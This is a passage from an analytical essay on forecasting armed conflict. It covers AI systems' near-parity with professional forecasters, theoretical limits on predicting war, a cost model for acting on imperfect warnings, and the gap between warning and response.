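The best evidence on current systems comes from general forecasting tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs AI systems against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap is well within the range of chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

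Other results support this. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test in July. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. These systems usually combine a language model with software for searching and forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

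Given these results, the poor scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are a bad guide to what systems can do in late 2026. But the results combine many subjects, so near-parity overall does not establish parity on war. The questions are also limited to those somebody thought worth asking, whereas VIEWS and conflictforecast.org forecast for every country each month, including countries that get little attention.

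Betting sites could provide a steady supply of new test questions. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 199 conflict markets on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi that settle daily or weekly. But these sites, too, are unlikely to have a market on a first outbreak of conflict in a country that has been peaceful for decades.

None of the studies above compares a language model with VIEWS. A language model could make the same monthly forecasts for every country at little cost, and its forecasts for long-peaceful countries would show whether reading the news helps predict outbreaks of conflict that are hard to foresee.

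## Limits on prediction and the value of an imperfect forecast

People and models that forecast conflict from news can detect only the warning signs that the news contains. Several political scientists argue that many wars begin for reasons that leave too little trace, so more data and better models will improve forecasts only slightly. Some of their arguments imply that forecasters cannot even rank countries by risk, while others imply only that forecasters cannot predict when violence will begin.

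### Complexity and changing rules

In a 2017 article in *Science*, Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann gave three reasons to lower expectations: conflict is complex, its rules change over time, and the data on it are poor. They doubted that forecasts for whole countries would improve much.

Complexity mainly limits how far ahead a forecast can reach. Schrodt (2018) pointed out in *Forecasting of Political Conflict* that even a simple equation, x(t+1) = a·x(t)² + b·x(t), can produce numbers that look random. With a = −4 and b = 4, a series that starts at 0.300 and one that starts at 0.301 are both near 0.02 after four steps, but after ten steps the first is at 0.04 and the second at 0.62. Someone who can measure the starting point only to within 0.001 can therefore predict four steps ahead but not ten.

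The eventual size of a war seems especially hard to predict. In the simulations in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, a civil war in a smaller country could kill more people than one in a much larger country. Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven conflict classification exposes weak predictive indicators*, sorted conflicts into three types using indicators such as population, infrastructure and economic output. Knowing a conflict's type made its death toll and duration harder to predict. They attribute this to the weak statistical link between the indicators and the conflicts.

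Some forecasters reply that complexity is a reason to change the models rather than stop forecasting. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) selects a separate set of predictors for each country and updates the selection over time, instead of assuming that one model fits every country. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus entered this method in the first VIEWS contest, where its large errors may be partly due to the small number of wars in each country's data.

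Some evidence counters the worry about changing rules, at least over short periods. The live VIEWS forecasts did roughly as well as the team's tests on past data, which would be unlikely if the patterns changed within a year or two. Cederman and Weidmann therefore make a strong case against precise, long-range forecasts for whole countries, but it doesn't rule out useful estimates of risk.

### Hidden resolve

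In 1999, Erik Gartzke built on James Fearon's point that war wastes resources, so two sides that knew each other's strength and resolve could both do better by making a deal. They fight when one side misjudges what the other will accept. Observable data can't reveal this mistake in advance, he argued, because the leaders have already taken the same data into account. Gartzke concluded that "war is in the error term", the part of a statistical model that its variables do not explain.

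In a made-up example, a government and a rebel region dispute $100 million in oil income. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth $50 million to each before costs. A war would cost the government $20 million. It would cost the rebels $10 million if they are determined and $30 million if they are not, and only the rebels know which. Determined rebels will accept $40 million or more, while the others will accept $20 million or more.

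If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the rebels are determined, its best choice is to offer $20 million. It then has a 90% chance of keeping $80 million and a 10% chance of a war that is worth $30 million to it, an average of $75 million. The safe offer of $40 million would leave it only $60 million. An outsider who knows everything the government knows can put the risk of war at 10% but can't tell whether this dispute will end in war.

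More public information doesn't solve the problem, because the government reacts to it too. If a newspaper reports that the rebels are buying weapons, the government may raise its estimate from 10% to 50%. The safe offer is the better choice at any estimate above 40%, so the government makes it and the risk of war falls to zero. The report could have been a sign of danger if the government had ignored it.

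Even if Gartzke's argument is right, a forecaster who knows that a dispute exists can still put the risk at 10% rather than the 0.2% typical of a country at peace for ten years. Mueller and Rauh's results on hard onsets are consistent with this, since their forecasts from news text ranked countries by risk fairly well but most of the alarms were false. Poor data could produce the same pattern, so the results don't confirm Gartzke's explanation. His argument also probably applies better to large wars between organised sides than to many of the outbreaks in the UCDP data, where a single death is enough to count.

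Combatants also have reasons to be unpredictable once a war is under way. Schrodt notes that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy can be to act at random, since a group that always attacks on the same road will soon meet an ambush. According to The World's *Big data may predict where —but not when —conflict happens*, both sides may also hold off from attacking a place because each expects the other to do so. These motives limit forecasts of the day and village of an attack, but matter much less for forecasting whether a country will be at war next year.

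### Slow conditions and sudden triggers

Schrodt thinks that most of the power to predict war comes from slow structural conditions, such as poverty and weak government, rather than from the triggers people usually cite, such as an assassination or a rigged election. His main evidence is that forecasts two years ahead are not much less accurate than forecasts six months ahead. If triggers mattered most, accuracy should drop quickly as the forecast period gets longer. He adds that models based on triggers generally do poorly except as explanations after the event.

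Schrodt's main example is the Political Instability Task Force, the research group that later helped to fund ICEWS. According to his *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict* (2021), the group has collected about 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to be important. Its working models typically use about five, including infant mortality, an indirect measure of development.

Schrodt also argues that forecasting accuracy has a "speed limit". Careful models of many kinds and the best human forecasters reach 80% to 85% accuracy for events 6 to 24 months ahead, and he advises extreme scepticism towards any claim of higher accuracy. In his 2021 talk he explained that he meant an AUC of around 0.8. Part of the limit comes from errors in the data. If the data are 80% reliable, he says, accuracy can't exceed the square root of 0.8, or about 90%.

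Later models have scored well above 0.8, but mostly on tests that include countries with recent violence. On hard onsets, the models of Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues scored close to Schrodt's limit. Their tests also partly support his view of triggers, since the text model's score for first deaths fell only a little when the forecast period grew from one month to a year.

But in the same study, slow-moving variables predicted hard onsets less well than the news did. The news therefore seems to contain information that the usual structural data lack, although some of it may be a better measure of slow-moving conditions rather than a sign of a coming trigger.

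Schrodt argues that forecasters cannot predict the precise timing of conflict but can still forecast it with a good deal of skill. He distinguishes rare events from "black swans", which remain improbable whatever else one knows. A rare cancer is not a black swan if it mostly affects people with a particular mutation, because doctors can test for the mutation. He considers forecasting by country and year essentially solved, and thinks that forecasting for smaller areas and shorter periods is harder and more useful.

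### Conflict that feeds on itself

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, argue that the predictive power comes from the violence itself. An attack provokes retaliation, which provokes another attack. Armed groups also need time to replace their wounded and bring up supplies, so violence comes in waves. Recent death counts reflect these patterns directly, while a country's income or type of government barely changes from month to month.

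One study compared models that forecast conflict deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024. One model used deaths in each of the past six months and the total for the past year. Another also used income, population, ethnic diversity and a score for how democratic the country was. In nearly all cases the simpler model did as well or better, and the results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

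Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found much the same for communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. Data on the environment and on government each improved the forecasts when the model had no record of past violence, but neither made a real difference once that record was included. They argue that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government, so adding data on these causes improves the forecasts little.

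In the simplest form of the theory, next month's violence is a fixed share of this month's plus a random shock. If the share is 0.8, a country with 100 deaths this month gets a forecast of 80 for next month and 64 for the month after. A country with no deaths gets a forecast of zero, however tense it is. The equation assumes that nobody can predict the shock, and the dispute is over whether the news gives some sign of it.

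Chadefaux and Schincariol did not test that point. They included only countries with at least 50 months of deadly violence, and their extra variables changed slowly and did not include news text or event counts. They acknowledge that the finding may not hold for outbreaks in peaceful countries, where past deaths give no signal. Mueller and Rauh's results for first deaths after a long peace suggest that it does not. The self-feeding argument is convincing for wars under way but is of little use in explaining how they start.

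### Where but not when

If poor data were the main obstacle to prediction, forecasts should work best in the countries with the best records. Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) tested this in Colombia and Indonesia in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*. In Indonesia, researchers had collected every available archive of 120 local newspapers and coded the violence by cause. In Colombia, a network of Catholic priests supplemented the press reports, which was crucial for remote areas. The team added more than 350 predictors for each country, including rainfall, crop prices, election results and terrain ruggedness.

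The models forecast violence one year ahead for each Colombian municipality and Indonesian subdistrict, areas with a few tens of thousands of people. The table gives AUCs from the 2019 working paper. A sharp rise means an increase of one standard deviation over the previous year, about five incidents in Indonesia and three or four in Colombia.

| Predictors | Five or more incidents, Indonesia | Five or more incidents, Colombia | Sharp rise, Indonesia | Sharp rise, Colombia |
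|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Detailed record of past violence | 0.929 | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| Last year's value of the outcome | 0.808 | 0.748 | 0.527 | 0.521 |
| Traits that stay the same | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.768 |
| Conditions that change | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.750 |

The models scored about 0.8 for sharp rises by learning which places are prone to them. They reached almost the same scores with traits such as terrain, which can't show when a rise will happen. Suppose that one district in ten is volatile and has one sharp rise in four years, while the other nine have none. A model that flags the volatile district every year has an AUC of 0.96 over the 40 district-years, although it can't distinguish the year of the rise from the other three.

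Bazzi and colleagues' models did poorly at predicting how far violence in a given year would depart from a place's own average. Adding shocks such as natural disasters and changes in crop prices improved the forecasts little, even though many studies have found that these shocks affect violence. The researchers concluded that even these "best case" data do not give a workable early-warning system.

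The study's models identified the most violent places very well but predicted the timing of violence poorly. It is less clear whether more data would help with timing. The World reported that the team largely dismissed the idea, because the models were as bad at timing with all the years of data as with only the first few. In the working paper, the team is more open to it. When they trained the models on some districts and tested them on others over the same years, data on shocks usually did help. One explanation is that the earlier years did not contain the kinds of shock that came later, so a longer record might eventually improve the forecasts. The team also suggests trying more frequent data from phones, social media and the news.

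Forecasters who use text make the same point. *From Newswire to Nexus* argues that static data are unsuitable for forecasting changes in violence, and proposes tracking news coverage of each armed actor. Bazzi and colleagues used yearly predictors, so their results can't show whether news from the month before an outbreak contains a warning. Mueller and Rauh's 2018 study used only changes within each country and found that news text had some power to predict when a conflict would begin.

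### When an imperfect forecast pays

A forecast that can't give the date of a war may still be worth having if acting on it is cheap enough. Mueller and Rauh built a simple model of this tradeoff. A decision maker sees a forecast risk for each country and acts wherever the risk is above a threshold. Acting costs money whether or not the alarm is right, but if it is right, the action prevents the war with some fixed probability. If the decision maker does nothing and war comes, the country suffers the full damage. The best threshold minimizes the total cost of wars and actions.

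In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster raises 100 alarms, of which 10 are right, so precision is 10%. The United Nations spends $20 million per alarm on mediators and emergency aid. This prevents one in five of the wars that would otherwise happen, and an average war causes $5 billion of damage.

- The 100 actions cost $2 billion.
- Two of the 10 wars do not happen, which saves $10 billion.
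- The net gain is $8 billion, although 90 of the 100 actions went to countries where no war was coming.

In general, an alarm pays for itself if its chance of being right is higher than

cost of acting ÷ (chance that the action works × damage from a war)

In the example, this is $20 million ÷ (0.2 × $5 billion), or 2%. The required precision rises quickly as the action becomes more expensive:

| Action (invented figures) | Cost per alarm | Chance that it works | Precision needed |
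|---|---|---|---|
| Mediators and emergency aid | $20 million | 20% | 2% |
| Large aid programme | $200 million | 25% | 16% |
| Peacekeeping force | $1 billion | 40% | 50% |

A forecast can therefore be good enough to justify sending a mediator and nowhere near good enough to justify sending troops.

A forecast that saves more money than it costs may still prevent few wars. If there were 50 wars in all, the 10 correct alarms give a recall of 20%, and 48 wars still happen. The value of news also depends on how well an official could have forecast without it. If a list of countries with recent violence had produced eight correct alarms out of 100, the news adds only two more, which prevent 0.4 wars on average and save $2 billion.

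Mueller and Rauh applied the model to their own forecasts for 2005 to 2020. They assumed that each outbreak causes $100 billion of damage and that acting costs $1 billion per country per month. If one action in four works, the formula gives a threshold of 4%, and the best threshold in their test was 4.7%. The decision maker would have acted in about 25 countries a month, and an outbreak would have followed 16% of the time. This would have saved $13 trillion compared with never acting. If only one action in 20 works, the best threshold rises to about 20%, and the decision maker would have acted in about 10 countries a month and saved $1 trillion.

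They call these assumptions relatively conservative, but $100 billion of damage is very high for an outbreak that may involve a single death. Acting in 25 countries a month for 187 months means about 4,700 actions, and 16% of those is about 750 outbreaks. At $100 billion each, those outbreaks would have caused $75 trillion of damage, about as much as the whole world produced in 2015. For comparison, Mueller and Rauh cite a World Bank estimate that six years of war in Syria, one of the worst wars of the period, cost $226 billion in lost output. If the average outbreak costs $10 billion, the threshold rises from 4% to 40%, and almost no long-peaceful country would ever cross it.

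*Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that puts the return on prevention at $26 to $75 for each dollar spent in countries that have not yet had a conflict, compared with about $4 in Mueller and Rauh's more favourable case. A gap this large suggests that the estimated return depends more on the assumed costs than on the quality of the forecasts. Mueller and Rauh note that good estimates of the cost and effect of prevention are hard to find because nobody systematically measures such efforts outside countries with a history of conflict.

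The model also treats each month separately, which probably undervalues early warnings. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the forecast risk stayed above the threshold for a long time before violence broke out. Each of those months counts as a false alarm in the usual scoring. If better policing or an agreement with a local opposition has effects that last for years, acting on those alarms might have prevented the violence.

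### Warnings that change the outcome

If a government or the United Nations acts on a warning and prevents a war, the warning looks wrong. In the invented example, 10 of the 100 alarms were right. If action prevented two of those wars, the record would show only eight, and the measured precision would fall from 10% to 8%. If action prevented every predicted war, the measured precision would be zero, even for a perfect system.

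A published forecast can also make violence more likely. Mueller and Rauh warn that it may change what local or foreign groups believe. Investors might leave a country that a well-known site lists as dangerous, and an armed group might start buying weapons because it expects others to do so. The forecast would then help cause the violence it predicted and get a better score as a result. Mueller and Rauh's cost model leaves out both effects because it assumes that the risk does not react to the forecast.

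Forecasters could measure the effect of acting on warnings by recording who acted on each one and comparing the outcomes with those in countries at similar risk where nobody acted. But officials tend to act where they have reason to think the danger is greatest, so the two groups would differ from the start. Acting on a random half of the warnings would solve this, though few governments would agree to it when lives are at stake.

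Schrodt said in 2018 that models could become less accurate because people were averting crises, but he did not expect this to happen any time soon. Averted crises are therefore unlikely to have lowered the scores in earlier sections by much.

### Who acts on the warning

The decision maker in Mueller and Rauh's model wants to minimise the total cost of war, but a real government may care more about staying in power. For such a government, a forecast of protest in a particular city is a reason to arrest the organisers or cut off the internet, and a false alarm harms the people arrested. Repression can also provoke the violence it is meant to prevent. In the cost model, this would be equivalent to a negative chance that the action works, and a more accurate forecast would do more harm.

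Schrodt said at the United Nations in 2018 that forecasters had generally had the luxury of being ignored, and asked what would happen if governments started to pay attention. He was also concerned about the journalists, local partners and aid organisations whose reports feed the databases. If a regime or a gang learns that local reports lead to foreign pressure, it has a reason to silence the people who write them, which would also remove information the forecasts need.

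The risk is larger with systems that few outsiders can examine. Monnier and colleagues report that defence and intelligence warning systems are far ahead of those that development agencies use, and that Palantir's Gotham platform already combines forecasts with recommended responses. They want aid organisations to have open systems with ethical safeguards so that these organisations do not fall further behind. Liiv et al. (2025), in *Data for Peace*, describe a study of forecasting in Afghanistan in which combining human judgement with machine learning was more accurate. The study's researchers also warned against relying too heavily on the computer's results.

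Global Observatory's *From Consensus to Implementation* (2026), an account of the first UN Peacebuilding Week, notes that developers train AI systems mostly on European, North American and English-language sources. A Microsoft representative at the event acknowledged that most AI labs consult local people only after the design phase. This is a practical as well as an ethical problem for conflict forecasting, because local people know which reports to distrust.

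### From warning to action

Practitioners say that even good warnings seldom lead to action. Uppsala University's *Data for Peace Conference* (2026) page describes early warning in peacebuilding as "underused and underfunded". At the conference, held in Stockholm in June 2026, the Danish Refugee Council ran a panel on what it called the action gap. According to the panel description in Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)*, warnings are becoming more credible and timely and communities respond to them, but humanitarian systems still struggle to act.

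*Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), the organisers' report from the Center on International Cooperation, identifies trust, accountability and political will as the harder problems, and raises the question of whom early-warning systems serve. Kovalevski (2026) summarises a panel that found a similar gap in disaster relief, where technically sound warnings often fail to produce timely help. This is all testimony from people who work on early warning and want more funding for it. Nobody seems to have measured what share of conflict warnings led to action.

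Monnier and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Donors demand more certainty than a forecast can give, and existing crises take up their attention and money. In 2025 the humanitarian sector was $32 billion short. Many places lack the staff to respond quickly, and agencies have not agreed on what level of risk should trigger a response. A warning may also not identify the cause, so officials don't know whether to send food, mediators or police. A model that estimates a 15% risk because a country resembles earlier cases has this weakness.

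Monnier and colleagues attribute the gap between warning and action to officials' reluctance, not to weak evidence. This is probably only half right, because an official who ignores an alarm with 10% precision may be timid or may have only expensive responses to choose from. The cost model suggests that deciding in advance on cheap responses worth taking even at low precision would address both problems. Monnier and colleagues recommend clear thresholds for action, shared rules for responding and flexible funding over several years, which would make such responses possible.

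Experience inside governments is mixed. Schrodt recalls a manager at IARPA, which funded EMBERS, saying at a meeting that analysts had no use for event data. Twelve hours later, at the same meeting, a government analyst told him, "We love your event data tension model!" Schrodt notes that industries have typically needed about 20 years to absorb a new technology such as electricity or computers. CCEW's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports that participants at a German government-backed meeting that year agreed that models can make human judgement faster and better but can't replace it.

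The gap between forecasting conflict and responding to it is probably widest for hard onsets. According to Monnier and colleagues, existing warning and response systems concentrate on about 40 "fragile" or "conflict-affected" states, many of which are presumably already in the conflict trap. News adds most to forecasts of first outbreaks elsewhere, where the fewest people are ready to respond.
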